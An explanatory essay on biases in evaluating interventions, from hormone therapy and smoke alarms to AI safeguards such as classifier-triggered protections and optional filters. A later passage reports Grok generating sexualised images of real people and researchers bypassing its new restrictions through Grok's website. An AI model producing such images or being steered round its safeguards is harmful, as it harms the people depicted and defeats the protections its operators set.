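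The studies also began follow-up at different points. The trial followed women from the day they were assigned to hormones, while observational studies mostly enrolled women who were already taking them. *Point: Incident Exposures, Prevalent Exposures, and Causal Inference* explains how this difference can distort the results. In the trials, hormones raised the risk of a heart attack during the first years of use, and the risk later fell. A woman who had a heart attack soon after starting might have died or stopped the hormones before an observational study could enroll her as a current user. The women who remained had already come through the period of higher risk. Epidemiologists call the resulting error prevalent-user bias.

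Hernán, Alonso and colleagues (2008), in *Observational studies analyzed like randomized experiments*, tested this explanation on the nurses' data. They treated the study as a series of small trials. In each one, they compared eligible women who started hormones at that point with eligible women who did not, and kept every woman in her original group whatever she did later, as in an intention-to-treat analysis.

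The apparent benefit largely disappeared, with a hazard ratio of 0.96 (0.78 to 1.18) over the whole follow-up and 1.42 (0.92 to 2.20) in the first two years. The ratio was 0.84 for women who had reached menopause within the past ten years and 1.12 for the others, although that difference could be due to chance. Hernán and colleagues conclude that length of follow-up and time since menopause could explain most of the disagreement with the trial, whose participants were often well past menopause.

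This evidence favours timing over lifestyle as the main explanation. Hernán and colleagues studied the same cohort of nurses, so if unrecorded healthy habits had produced most of the original 39%, women who had just started hormones should have shown a similar benefit. The two explanations overlap, however. Women who have taken hormones for years are also women who stick with a treatment, so studying new starters removes some adherence bias along with the prevalent-user bias.

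*Identifying and avoiding design related biases in observational studies* (Hansford, Islam and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of 200 observational drug studies in which more than three-quarters had at least one avoidable bias from mismatched starting points.

### Semaglutide and Alzheimer's disease

Semaglutide, a GLP-1 receptor agonist, is a drug for type 2 diabetes and obesity. Several large observational studies found less dementia among people with diabetes who took GLP-1 receptor agonists. In *Associations of semaglutide with first-time diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) used American health records to emulate seven trials, each comparing new users of semaglutide with new users of another diabetes treatment. Over three years, the hazard ratio for a first diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease was 0.33 (0.21 to 0.51) against insulin and 0.59 (0.37 to 0.95)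 against other GLP-1 receptor agonists.

The study avoided prevalent-user bias by following people from their first prescription, and it matched the groups on more than 50 recorded characteristics. But following people from their first prescription does not correct for differences in unrecorded characteristics. The curves for semaglutide and the other drugs began to separate within 30 days, a warning sign that such differences may have remained.

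In *Falsification periods seen with an immediate reduction in Alzheimer's disease with semaglutide*, Widera (2025) argues that the reduction appeared too soon for the drug to have caused it, because the disease takes years to develop. He calls this early interval a falsification period, a time when even an effective treatment should not yet make a difference. Jackson and colleagues used the weeks before the influenza season in the same way. Widera adds that another study using the same database and similar methods found an immediate fall in colon and liver cancer among semaglutide users. Few people were diagnosed with Alzheimer's disease in the first month, so chance could have separated the curves, but the cancer result makes that explanation less convincing.

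Two randomised trials, evoke and evoke+, tested semaglutide in people who already had early Alzheimer's disease. *Results of EVOKE and EVOKE+ trials show no effect of oral semaglutide* (Alzheimer Europe, 2025) covers the first presentation of the results, in December 2025, and *Efficacy and safety of oral semaglutide 14 mg (flexible dose)* (Cummings, Atri and colleagues, 2026) reports them in full. The trials assigned 3,808 people to semaglutide or placebo and scored their thinking and daily functioning on a scale where higher is worse. Over two years, scores in evoke rose by 2.3 points in both groups. In evoke+, they rose by 2.2 points with semaglutide and 2.1 with placebo. The designers had hoped semaglutide would slow the decline by 0.44 points. The estimated differences between semaglutide and placebo were −0.08 (−0.35 to 0.20) in evoke and 0.10 (−0.17 to 0.38) in evoke+, so both trials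 ruled out a benefit of that size.

However, the trials tested whether semaglutide slows a disease that has already begun, while the observational studies used health records to examine whether people with diabetes get a diagnosis in the first place. Cummings and colleagues list this difference among several possible reasons for the disagreement, along with the longer treatment covered by some patient registries. Novo Nordisk, which makes semaglutide, funded the trials and employs several of the researchers, so they may have an interest in keeping open the possibility that the drug works as prevention. Some randomised evidence does support that possibility. In a pooled analysis of three trials of GLP-1 drugs for heart disease in 15,280 people with diabetes, the hazard ratio for dementia was 0.47 (0.25 to 0.86). The healthy-user effect cannot explain a difference between randomised groups,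 but the researchers chose this analysis after the trials had ended, and the interval is wide.

Semaglutide does not noticeably slow early Alzheimer's disease. Whether it helps prevent the disease is unsettled, but a reduction of two-thirds is probably far too large. The benefit shrank when the comparison group took drugs more similar to semaglutide. ACP's *Dementia risk similar with GLP-1 receptor agonists, DPP-4 inhibitors* (2025) describes a study of Medicare patients that found no significant difference in dementia between people starting GLP-1 drugs and people starting another common second-choice treatment for diabetes.

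Before the trials, several observational studies had agreed, and animal experiments had suggested ways the drug might work. Agreement between observational studies is weaker evidence than it seems if they share a bias. The drug was new and expensive, so the people who received it may have differed from other patients in similar ways in every database.

### When protection goes to the people at highest risk

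Insulin patients are selected in a different way, because doctors often turn to insulin when other drugs no longer control a patient's diabetes. Before matching, the insulin patients in the 2024 study were on average almost seven years older than the semaglutide patients, and 2.9% already had a diagnosis of unspecified dementia, compared with 0.3% of the semaglutide patients. If matching did not fully remove these differences, insulin would look worse than it is, and semaglutide would look better by comparison.

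When people receive an intervention because they are at higher risk, comparing them with people who did not receive it understates its benefit or makes it look harmful. This is called confounding by indication, and it may also explain why hospital care looked harmful in the American health survey.

An AI company can create a very large difference between protected and unprotected users if it assigns safeguards using a risk classifier, a program that estimates how likely a user or conversation is to lead to harm. Suppose a service has 100,000 users, and its classifier flags 5,000 of them. Without a safeguard, the flagged users would have 20 incidents per 1,000 people each month, and the others would have 2. The company turns on a safeguard for the flagged users only, and the safeguard cuts their risk by 40%.

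| | Flagged users (safeguard on) | Other users (safeguard off) |
|---|---|---|
| Number of users | 5,000 | 95,000 |
| Incidents per 1,000 with no safeguard | 20 | 2 |
| Incidents per 1,000 as things are | 12 | 2 |
| Incidents prevented each month | 40 | 0 |

An analyst who compares the two groups finds 12 incidents per 1,000 with the safeguard and 2 without it, so the safeguard seems to multiply the risk by six. It actually prevents 8 incidents per 1,000 among its users, who would have had 20 without it. The observed difference of +10 is the sum of an effect of −8 and a selection bias of +18. In ratios, the safeguard multiplies risk by 0.6, but its users start with 10 times the risk of the other group. If the company believed the comparison and removed the safeguard, monthly incidents would rise from 250 to 290.

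The safeguard would have to prevent more than 90% of incidents among flagged users before it looked useful. The problem gets worse as the classifier improves. A poor classifier might flag users with only twice the risk of the rest, and the same safeguard would show an apparent ratio of 0.6 × 2, or 1.2. With the better classifier the ratio is 0.6 × 10, or 6, even though the safeguard is just as effective for each person it reaches and those people need it more.

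### Predicting the direction of the bias

The direction of the bias depends on which group would have had more incidents if nobody had the safeguard. The comparison overstates the benefit if that is the unprotected group, but if it is the protected group, the comparison understates the benefit and may even make the safeguard appear harmful.

A single confounder makes a safeguard look worse than it is if it shifts people's risk and their likelihood of having the safeguard in the same direction, and better than it is if it shifts them in opposite directions. The table applies this rule to some AI features. Its entries are predictions based on how people come to have each feature, not measured biases.

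| Feature and factor | Chance of having the safeguard | Risk of an incident | How the safeguard looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optional filter; the user is cautious | Higher | Lower | Better than it is |
| Filter that users can turn off; the user wants dangerous advice | Lower | Higher | Better than it is |
| Optional filter; the user spends hours a day on the service | Higher, if heavy users explore the settings more | Higher | Worse than it is |
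| Parental controls; the parent is already worried about the child | Higher | Higher | Worse than it is |
| Automatic warning; the classifier gives a high score | Higher | Higher | Worse than it is |

When users turn on a feature themselves, a good first guess is that they are more cautious than those who don't, which would make the estimated benefit too large. The people in Young and Dillon's study who opted into a Windows feature also selected themselves, but a productivity feature may not attract the same people as a safety filter. People can also choose protection in response to danger, as worried parents do.

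Adherence and prevalent-user bias can also distort the estimate. Suppose a company compares people who have kept a filter on for six months with people who have it off. Users who repeatedly triggered the filter will often have switched it off by then, and many of them were asking for risky things. Those who kept it on may hardly have needed it. If the company counts only current accounts, it will also miss anyone who came to harm early and left. It could avoid some of this bias by following everyone from the day they turned the filter on, as Hernán and colleagues did with the nurses.

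Several factors usually operate together, and the rule gives a clear answer only when they all bias the estimate in the same direction or one outweighs the rest. In the optional safeguard example, the true ratio is 0.80 and caution gives adopters a baseline ratio of 0.57. If adopters also use the service more, and this independently raises their risk by 50%, the apparent ratio is 0.80 × 0.57 × 1.5, or about 0.68, a 32% cut. The logs record hours of use but not caution, so a careful analyst adjusts for hours. This moves the estimate from 32% to about 55%, further from the true 20%. The influenza vaccine estimates also moved further from the truth when researchers adjusted them for diagnosed illness, and the same could easily happen with deployment logs.

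The direction of the bias is easier to predict when a classifier triggers the safeguard. If the classifier works, flagged users are at higher risk, so a simple comparison makes the safeguard look worse than it is. Unlike the vaccine researchers, the company can record the exact score that decided who got the safeguard. But ordinary adjustment compares protected and unprotected people with the same score. If everyone above the threshold has the safeguard and nobody below it does, the log contains no such matches, however many users it covers.

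## Interventions introduced when or where harm is at its worst

A company that doubts whether adopters resemble its other users can instead use a before-and-after comparison, which measures the incident rate in one group or place before and after an intervention. Steady differences between people cancel out, since most users who were careful in March are still careful in April. However, differences between the two periods can still bias the result, and organisations seldom choose the date or place of an intervention at random. They tend to act after an unusually bad month, or in an area with an unusually bad record.

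### A patch that does nothing

Suppose an AI company counts incidents in several hundred product areas, such as tutoring, travel booking and medical questions. Every area is equally risky and averages 10 incidents a month, so monthly counts vary only by chance. The company picks the tenth of areas with the most incidents in one month and applies a patch to them that has no effect.

Those areas will have averaged about 15.9 incidents in the month used to select them. The next month they average 10, because their bad luck does not carry over, so incidents seem to have fallen by 37%.

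Statisticians call this regression to the mean, the tendency of units picked for an extreme value to be less extreme when measured again. Bad luck had raised the areas' first counts above their underlying risk of 10. A month later the risk was the same but the bad luck had passed, so the counts fell.

Comparing the patched areas with the others makes the error worse. Without the unlucky tenth, the remaining areas are slightly lucky, averaging about 9.3 incidents. Their average also returns to 10, a rise of 7%. An analyst who compared the fall in the patched areas with the rise in the others would estimate the benefit at 41%.

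Real product areas do differ in risk, and then the regression is only partial. If r is the correlation between one month's counts and the next, and the relationship is roughly a straight line,

expected next count = average + r × (this month's count − average).

In the example r is zero, so the areas return all the way to 10. If r were 0.5, we would expect an area with 18 incidents to have 14 the next month, a fall of 22% without any patch. Serious incidents are rare, so chance strongly affects monthly counts, and r will often be low.

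A health programme in Camden, New Jersey, shows how large the error can be. Nurses, social workers and community health workers visited patients who had just left hospital and had at least one other admission in the previous six months. Finkelstein, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Health Care Hotspotting*, randomly assigned 800 such patients to the programme or to usual care. Admissions among the programme's patients fell by 38 percentage points between the six months before they enrolled and the six months after, but they fell just as much in the control group. Within 180 days, 62.3% of the programme's patients were back in hospital, against 61.7% of the control group.

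Both estimates came from the same patients in the same programme, so differences in population or delivery cannot explain the gap. Some of the fall may have been ordinary recovery rather than luck, but the control group allows for both. Finkelstein told MIT News that health care interventions almost by definition begin when health is unusually poor or costs are high.

Programmes that respond to extreme values can still work. Pupils often receive tutoring because they have fallen behind, and tutoring consistently improved learning across 96 trials cited in *Regression to the mean*, a guide from J-PAL, a network of researchers who run randomised trials.

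### Free smoke alarms in Oklahoma City

From September 1987, Oklahoma's health department recorded every burn or smoke injury in Oklahoma City that led to a hospital stay or a death. By April 1990, house fires had injured 66 people this seriously. Thirty of them were injured in a 24-square-mile area with 16% of the city's population. The department and local volunteers chose that area for a door-to-door giveaway of 10,100 smoke alarms between May and November 1990. *Surveillance and Prevention of Residential-Fire Injuries* (Mallonee, Istre and colleagues, 1996) compared the area with the rest of the city.

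| | Giveaway area | Rest of the city |
|---|---|---|
| Injuries in the 32 months before | 30 | 36 |
| Injuries in the 48 months after | 9 | 58 |
| Yearly rate per 100,000 before | 15.3 | 3.6 |
| Yearly rate per 100,000 after | 3.1 | 3.9 |
| Change in rate | −80% | +8% |

The alarms alone cannot have caused a fall of 80%, as Mallonee and colleagues themselves wrote. Only 34% of homes in the area had lacked an alarm, and the volunteers reached about 78% of those. Firefighters later inspected homes that had received an alarm and found it properly installed and working in 61% of them after three months, 51% after a year and 45% after four years.

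These figures give a rough upper limit on how much the alarms could have reduced injuries. Before the giveaway, 26 of the 30 injuries (87%) happened in homes without a working alarm. If the programme reached 78% of such homes, half of the alarms were working at any one time, and a working alarm prevented every injury, injuries would fall by 0.87 × 0.78 × 0.5, or about 34%. Alarms do not prevent every injury, so their real contribution was probably smaller, unless the volunteers reached the most dangerous homes.

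Something else must account for the rest. Fires per 1,000 homes fell by 25% in the giveaway area, although smoke alarms do not stop fires from starting. Fires also fell by 18% elsewhere in the city, so part of this decline was a wider trend. The volunteers also handed out fire safety advice, which may have helped. Children playing with fire caused 47% of the area's injuries before the giveaway and none afterwards.

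Regression to the mean is another possible cause of the fall, because the department picked the area for its high injury rate. Mallonee and colleagues accept this but think the effect was minor, because they had nearly three years of earlier data and the fall was sudden and lasted for at least four years. However, regression also produces a sudden and lasting fall, since injuries return to their usual rate and stay near it. The researchers also point out that injuries per 100 fires fell from 5.0 to 1.3. But the earlier rate uses the same 30 injuries, so if chance had raised that count, it would have raised the rate too.

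The size of the fall is better evidence that regression to the mean does not explain most of it. If the area's true rate had always been 3.1 per 100,000, we would expect about six injuries in the 32 months before the giveaway. Chance could not plausibly raise that to the 30 recorded, even in the worst area on the map. It could raise an expected 20 to 30, in which case the true starting rate was about 10 per 100,000 and the real fall was 70%. Regression therefore probably explains some of the observed 80% fall, but not most of it.

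### The same giveaway in London

DiGuiseppi, Roberts and colleagues (2002), in *Incidence of fires and related injuries after giving out free smoke alarms*, tested a similar programme in a randomised trial. They paired 40 deprived electoral wards in inner London by level of deprivation and randomly chose one ward in each pair for the giveaway. Between July 1997 and January 1998 the programme gave out 20,050 alarms, aiming to reach the same share of homes as in Oklahoma City. The researchers then counted fires and injuries for two years. In this table, a ratio below 1 would favour the giveaway.

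| Outcome | Rate in giveaway wards ÷ rate in control wards (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| All fire injuries | 1.3 (0.9 to 1.9) |
| Hospital admissions and deaths | 1.3 (0.7 to 2.3) |
| Fires attended by the fire brigade | 1.1 (0.96 to 1.3) |

The trial found no benefit. Its closest match to the outcome measured in Oklahoma City was hospital admissions and deaths, for which the confidence interval rules out a reduction of 80% but not one of 30%.

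The trial also shows how unreliable a before-and-after comparison can be when events are rare. Admissions and deaths fell by 13% in the giveaway wards and by 50% in the control wards, which had no giveaway. The researchers chose the wards for deprivation, not for a recent rise in fires, so selection on past injuries is unlikely to explain the falls. They counted only 98 admissions and deaths in total, and counts that small vary a great deal by chance.

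Between 12 and 18 months after the giveaway, a researcher inspected a random sample of council homes. In the giveaway wards, 36 of 119 homes (30%) had an alarm installed, compared with 35 of 109 (32%) in the control wards. The alarm worked in 19 of 118 homes (16%) in the giveaway wards and 18 of 108 (17%) in the control wards. The giveaway had not increased the number of working alarms, so the trial could not test whether more working alarms would reduce injuries. DiGuiseppi and colleagues suggest that some people could not read the instructions, lacked tools or worried that their landlord would object. In small flats, false alarms from cooking may have led people to take out the batteries.

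In *Smoke detectors and house fires*, an editorial published with the trial, Pless (2002) considers regression to the mean a likely reason for Oklahoma City's apparent success. DiGuiseppi and colleagues think it may partly explain the difference between the cities, but also suggest that the two populations differed in how readily they installed and maintained the alarms.

The inspections suggest that delivery differed greatly between the two cities. Council homes made up 41% of households and received 67% of the alarms, so roughly 44% of council homes in the giveaway wards must have received one. If half of those alarms had been working a year later, as in Oklahoma City, the share of homes with a working alarm would have been about 20 points higher than in the control wards, but it was no higher. Program staff installed about the same small share of alarms in both cities (8% in London and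 9% in Oklahoma City), so the difference came mainly from what residents did.

That difference alone could have produced London's result, even if the Oklahoma City estimate had been correct. The gap between an 80% fall and no fall therefore does not measure the bias in the earlier study. Researchers would have needed to randomise the programme within Oklahoma City to measure that bias. Arai, Roen and colleagues (2005) found in *It might work in Oklahoma but will it work in Oakhampton?* that published studies of smoke-alarm programmes contained few details useful to people trying to run one, which makes it hard to separate the two explanations elsewhere.

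Programmes still choose areas this way. *Burn Prevention in the Home* (Lord, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) describes a campaign in which a burn centre in Richmond, Virginia, mapped the surrounding postcodes to find those with the most house fires. This is a sensible way to decide where alarms are needed, but a later before-and-after comparison will overstate their effect.

### What a longer baseline or a comparison area repairs

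Road engineers have studied regression to the mean more thoroughly than most, because they usually put speed cameras where there have been many accidents. *Costing lives or saving lives* (Mountain, Hirst and Maher, 2004) splits the change in accidents near 62 British cameras into four parts. The figures are percentages of the number of accidents before the cameras were installed, and the rows for trend and regression are calculated from the paper's published totals.

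| | All injury accidents | Fatal and serious accidents |
|---|---|---|
| National trend | +4 | −5 |
| Regression to the mean | −5 | −18 |
| Drivers taking other routes | −5 | −5 |
| Slower or more careful driving | −20 | −6 |
| Observed change | −26 | −34 |

Fatal and serious accidents fell by a third, but the cameras accounted for only 11 percentage points of this, with an interval from a 26% fall to a 9% rise. Nearly half of the 11 points came from traffic moving elsewhere, which may have moved some accidents rather than prevented them.

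To estimate the regression, Mountain and colleagues used a method called empirical Bayes. They first predicted how many accidents a road of that type, with that much traffic, would normally have. They then took a weighted average of the prediction and the site's own count:

estimated true level = w × prediction + (1 − w) × observed count, where w = 1 / (1 + prediction/1.9).

The 1.9 came from their data on one common type of road and reflects how much similar roads differ. If the prediction is 8 accidents, w is 0.19 and the estimate stays close to the site's own record. With the same 1.9 and a prediction of 1, w is 0.66 and the estimate moves most of the way to the prediction, so rare outcomes regress more. De Pauw, Daniels and colleagues found the same pattern at road sites chosen for their crash history, where regression to the mean was almost 9% for injury crashes and 37% for the most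 severe. An AI company could use this method, and the correction would be largest for the rare, severe incidents that are most likely to prompt a new safeguard.

The correction for regression to the mean depends on which sites are treated as similar. At 164 urban sites with mobile cameras, the estimated fall in fatal and serious collisions was 51.6% after allowing for the national trend, but only 17.6% after also allowing for regression. Allsop (2010), in *The Effectiveness of Speed Cameras*, thinks this correction is probably too large. Engineers had picked these sites for their history of speed-related collisions, so they were probably more dangerous than the ordinary roads used to predict their collision rates. He still concludes that cameras prevented about 1,000 deaths and serious injuries in Britain in the year to March 2004.

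Other work on dangerous road sites also found smaller effects in studies with better controls. *Redesigning Black Spots in Traffic* describes an analysis by Elvik of 36 before-and-after studies. Studies with no controls found that accidents fell by around 50% to 90%, while those that allowed for trends, regression to the mean and accidents moving to nearby roads found no statistically significant effect.

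A longer baseline can help, even without a statistical model. In the patch example, the 11 months before the bad one would average 10 incidents, so a comparison with those months would correctly show no effect. Including the bad month in a 12-month baseline would produce an apparent cut of about 5%. But if the company had picked the worst tenth by their totals for the whole year, the apparent cut would still be about 14%, because bad luck would have inflated the baseline totals.

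Connecticut's campaign against speeding shows how data from more years and places can help in evaluating an intervention. In 1955, 324 people died on the state's roads, a record for the decade. On 23 December, Governor Abraham Ribicoff announced that drivers convicted of speeding would lose their licences for at least 30 days. Deaths fell to 284 in 1956, and Ribicoff credited the programme with saving 40 lives.

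Campbell and Ross, in *The Connecticut Crackdown on Speeding*, examined traffic deaths from 1951 to 1959. Deaths had risen in 1955 by more than twice as much as they fell in 1956, and they had fallen almost as far in 1952 and 1954 without a crackdown. The record number of deaths in 1955 had probably prompted the crackdown, so deaths were likely to fall the next year anyway. Campbell and Ross then compared Connecticut with four nearby states that had much the same weather and the same new car models. Death rates fell in all four in 1956, and Rhode Island's fell by more than Connecticut's.

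This makes the first-year fall look unremarkable, but Connecticut's death rate kept falling until 1959, and the gap between Connecticut and the other states steadily widened, which regression to the mean doesn't explain. Campbell and Ross conclude that the crackdown may have worked, but that the data do not prove it. They also note that drivers in neighbouring states may have slowed down, in which case the comparison would understate the effect.

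The table sets out what each addition can do.

| Source of error | Longer baseline | Comparison area |
|---|---|---|
| A trend already under way | Removes it if the trend would have continued | Removes it if both areas share the trend |
| A chance peak that prompted the measure | Removes it if the baseline excludes the data used to choose the time or place | Removes it only if the comparison area had a similar peak |
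| Another change on the same date | Leaves it | Removes it if the change affects both areas equally |
| Harm that moves elsewhere | Leaves it | Exaggerates the benefit if the harm moves to the comparison area |

### Safeguards released after a scandal

AI companies often introduce safeguards in circumstances like Connecticut's, except that more things change at once. In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking its chatbot, Grok, to make real people in photographs appear undressed. The Decoder dates the surge to 31 December, after Elon Musk shared a picture of himself that Grok had made. Bloomberg's *Musk's Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reports a researcher's count of about 6,700 sexualised images an hour over a single 24-hour period. Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) reports that X soon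 limited image generation to paying users. On 14 January, X announced technical measures to stop Grok from putting real people in revealing clothing.

If the hourly count had fallen by 90% by the end of January, the fall could not all be credited to the technical measures. The 24-hour count came from the middle of a craze, which would probably have faded somewhat anyway. The paywall had also changed who could use the feature, and the news coverage could have discouraged some users while showing others what the tool could do.

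Some of the harm may also have moved, like the traffic that avoided the speed cameras. The Grok app still let people make images without paying. Euronews' *Elon Musk's Grok still being used to generate explicit images* (2026) reports that AI Forensics, a European non-profit, analysed 2,000 user conversations on 19 January and found that most depicted nudity or sexual activity. Its researchers could bypass the restrictions through Grok's own website. A count of images posted on X would miss images made on the app or website but not posted there, and so overstate the safeguard's effect.

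Sometimes a safeguard changes who the users are. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports that Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters, banned under-18s in October 2025 after lawsuits over teenagers' suicides and distress. Suppose teenagers were 10% of a service's users and had 10 incidents per 10,000 people each month, while adults had 2. Banning every teenager would cut the overall rate from 2.8 to 2, a fall of 29%, without making the service any safer for the remaining adults. If the company had also rewritten the chatbot's replies that month, it could easily attribute the fall to the new replies.

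The model may also change at the same time as the safeguard. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) describes several changes to ChatGPT, including reminders to take breaks, that OpenAI announced after the death of a 16-year-old, a lawsuit and wider criticism. When a safeguard arrives as part of a new model version, as with OpenAI's October 2025 update, a before-and-after comparison also includes the effects of everything else that changed in that version.

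A scandal can raise the number of recorded incidents while harm falls. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) compares the six months before and after each of 17 events involving self-driving cars, including the suspension of the robotaxi company Cruise in October 2023. After the suspension, incidents in a public database of AI incidents rose because media coverage had surged, while Cruise's collisions in official records fell to almost zero. Neither figure shows whether the cars had become safer to ride in, since the database partly measured media attention and the suspension had taken cars off the road. None of the 17 events had a statistically significant effect after correction for the number of tests.

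A longer record would help with some of these problems. *Large Language Lovers* (2026) uses one to study how the release of GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 affected an online community for people with AI partners. Its method, an interrupted time series, fits a line to the daily data before the event and tests whether the line jumps or changes slope afterwards. In symbols,

outcome on day t = a + b × t + c × A + d × A × (days since the event),

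where A is 0 before the event and 1 after it. The trend that was already under way is b, the immediate jump is c, and the change in slope is d. OpenAI presumably did not time the release to the mood of this community, so regression to the mean is not a particular worry. It would be if a company had released a safeguard because the series had just reached a record high. And c would still combine the effects of everything that changed on the same day.

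The most useful comparison for a safeguard released after a scandal would be with users who had the same model, the same press coverage and a month with as much harm, but no safeguard. A company that releases the safeguard to everyone at once has no such group, though a staggered rollout would provide one for a while.

### Time when the outcome could not happen

Timing can also mislead when an intervention was not introduced in a bad month. Immortal time bias comes from including follow-up time during which the treated could not have had the outcome. *Illustrating the structures of bias from immortal time using directed acyclic graphs* (Yang, Burgess and Schooling, 2025) illustrates this with the question of whether winning a Nobel Prize makes people live longer. A scientist who wins at 70 must have lived to 70, so crediting those years to the prize makes it look good for health.

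*Randomized Trials Built on Sand* (Suissa, 2012) shows how this error produced an apparent benefit from inhaled steroids for chronic lung disease. A Canadian study followed 22,620 patients for up to a year after they left hospital. It counted everyone who filled a prescription for the drug within 90 days as a user. A patient who died on day 20 without filling one was counted as a non-user, while a patient who filled one on day 80 must have survived the first 79 days. The study found a 29% lower death rate among users.

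Suissa reworked the comparison with rounded figures and an assumed average wait of 45 days before the first prescription. The two analyses differ only in where they count the combined 1,500 years that users spent waiting to start the drug.

| | Users | Non-users | Ratio of death rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 1,000 | 1,400 | |
| Years of follow-up, waiting time counted as use | 9,000 | 9,000 | |
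| Deaths per 100 years | 11.1 | 15.6 | 0.71 |
| Years of follow-up, waiting time counted as non-use | 7,500 | 10,500 | |
| Deaths per 100 years | 13.3 | 13.3 | 1.00 |

The correction removes the whole apparent benefit. In real records from 979 patients in another Canadian province, the same correction moved the hazard ratio from 0.69 to 1.00. TORCH, a randomised trial of 6,112 patients, later supported the corrected result. Over three years, 16.0% of patients on inhaled steroids alone died, compared with 15.2% on placebo.

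Leaving out people who start late does not solve the problem. A British study compared patients who received inhaled steroids on the day they left hospital with patients who received none all year. It excluded 2,769 patients who started the drug later, along with the time they had survived without it. The hazard ratio was 0.69, but Suissa reports that it would have been 1.48 if the comparison group had included these patients.

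Immortal time bias can also be present in a study whose result is plausible. *Quantifying Potential Immortal Time Bias in Observational Studies in Acute Severe Infection* estimates that, in one study, the bias could have made hydroxychloroquine look considerably better than it was. That study still found no benefit, as randomised trials did, perhaps because confounding by indication biased the estimate in the opposite direction.

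A company could easily make this mistake with a deployment log. Suppose it suspends accounts for dangerous use and wants to know whether an optional filter prevents suspensions. It compares users who enabled the filter at any time in their first 90 days with users who never did. Someone suspended on day 5 had little chance to enable it and will usually count as a non-user. Someone who enabled it on day 60 must have gone 59 days without a suspension, and the comparison counts those days in the filter's favour, so the filter would look protective even if it did nothing.

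Logs usually contain the dates needed to correct this. The company can count the days before a user turned on the filter as days without it, and compare people whose accounts are the same age, since suspensions may be most common in the first week. These corrections would not remove the difference in caution between people who choose a filter and people who don't.

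## Software logs checked against randomised rollouts

Software companies often record more about their users than a hospital or insurer records about its patients, so statistical adjustment might work better on their data. Researchers can check this when a company has also run a randomised trial of the same product. The approach goes back to 1986, when the economist Robert LaLonde tested whether existing statistical methods could reproduce the results of a randomised trial of job training. He concluded that the methods were not reliable. *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods* (Imbens and Xu, 2024) reports that, after nearly four decades of further work, such methods sometimes succeed, and researchers have better tools for judging when they are likely to.

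Three newer comparisons cover a Windows feature, Facebook advertising and training against fraudulent emails. Between them, they involve users who opt in, records with little information about people's motives, and rare outcomes, though none covers an AI safeguard.

### One Windows feature, released in two ways

By December 2022, a new Windows feature had been available for some months to anyone who switched it on in the settings. Microsoft then ran a two-week trial on 435,170 devices whose owners had not switched it on. It turned the feature on for a random 2.6% of them and made it unavailable on the rest. Young and Dillon compared this trial with 445,286 similar devices whose owners could choose for themselves, of which 4.5% had the feature on.

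The targeted outcome is a yes-or-no measure of device performance that the feature was meant to change. The general outcome is a continuous performance measure that the feature changed as a side effect. Microsoft released the data on condition that some details stay secret, so readers cannot tell what the feature does or whether a rise in either outcome is good.

People who opted in used their devices for an average of 54 hours over two weeks, compared with 38 hours for everyone else. Windows classed 69% of their devices as highly engaged, compared with 45% of the others. Heavy use is a likely confounder, because someone who is often at the computer has more chances to find a new setting and to run into performance problems. The data also cover browser use, region, manufacturer and the type of user, such as gamer or developer, but not why anyone wanted the feature.

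### Propensity scores and doubly robust estimation

When a log records dozens of characteristics, hardly any two users match on all of them, so comparing only matching users becomes impractical. Some of the medical studies used propensity scores, which reduce these characteristics, X, to one number, e(X), the probability that a user who has them adopts the feature.

An analyst first fits a model that gives each user a score, e(X), which is their predicted probability of adoption. She can then match adopters to non-adopters with similar scores, or weight each adopter by 1/e(X) and each non-adopter by 1/(1 − e(X)). Weighting gives more influence to users whose choice was unusual for people like them. The table applies this to the invented chatbot service, where 60% of cautious users and 10% of the others switched the safeguard on.

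| | Users | Weight | Users after weighting | Incidents per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious adopters | 12,000 | 1/0.6 | 20,000 | 0.8 |
| Other adopters | 8,000 | 1/0.1 | 80,000 | 4 |
| Cautious non-adopters | 8,000 | 1/0.4 | 20,000 | 1 |
| Other non-adopters | 72,000 | 1/0.9 | 80,000 | 5 |

After weighting, both groups contain the same mix of people. Their incident rates are 3.36 and 4.2 per 1,000, which gives the correct reduction of 20%, compared with 55% before weighting.

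Another approach is to model the outcome. Here the analyst predicts each user's outcome with the feature, μ₁(X), and without it, μ₀(X), and averages the difference. Doubly robust estimation combines the two approaches. For each user, it calculates

μ₁(X) − μ₀(X) + D × (Y − μ₁(X)) / e(X) − (1 − D) × (Y − μ₀(X)) / (1 − e(X)),

where D is 1 for adopters and 0 for non-adopters, and Y is the observed outcome. The average over all users is the estimated effect. The first two terms are the predicted effect, and the other two correct it using the prediction errors, weighted by the propensity score.

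Suppose the outcome model ignores caution and predicts 2.08 incidents per 1,000 for everyone with the safeguard and 4.6 for everyone without it. Adding the weighted errors raises the first figure by 1.28 and lowers the second by 0.40, which gives 3.36 and 4.2 again. The correct propensity scores make up for the bad outcome model. If the outcome model is right instead, its errors average zero for each type of user, so bad weights don't bias the estimate. The estimate is called "doubly robust" because only one of the two models has to be right.

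If the log does not record caution, neither model can use it. Every user then gets the same propensity score of 0.2, the errors average zero in both groups, and the estimate stays at the raw difference of −2.52 per 1,000.

All these methods therefore assume that the recorded characteristics capture every confounder, a condition called unconfoundedness. They also need overlap, meaning that every kind of user has some chance of adopting and some of not adopting. To improve overlap, Young and Dillon dropped devices whose estimated chance of opting in was below 2.6%. This removed 32% of the devices in the opt-in data, nearly all of them non-adopters. They applied the same cut to the trial.

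### One outcome recovered, one missed

In this table, the raw rows compare simple averages across all devices, and the adjusted rows give estimates after trimming.

| | General outcome (units hidden) | Targeted outcome (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Opt-in data, raw | +1.21 | −53 |
| Opt-in data, adjusted | +0.21 | −54 |
| Trial, raw | +0.43 | −38.5 |
| Trial, adjusted | +0.21 | −43 |

For the general outcome, the raw opt-in comparison overstated the effect almost sixfold, and adjustment removed the whole excess. All five methods Young and Dillon tried, including ordinary regression, gave results consistent with the trial. Trimming removed much of the excess, reducing the raw difference from 1.21 to 0.55 before any modelling of the outcome. The near-perfect match is partly luck, because the 95% intervals are wide, running from about 0.10 to 0.32 in the opt-in data and from 0.06 to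 0.36 in the trial.

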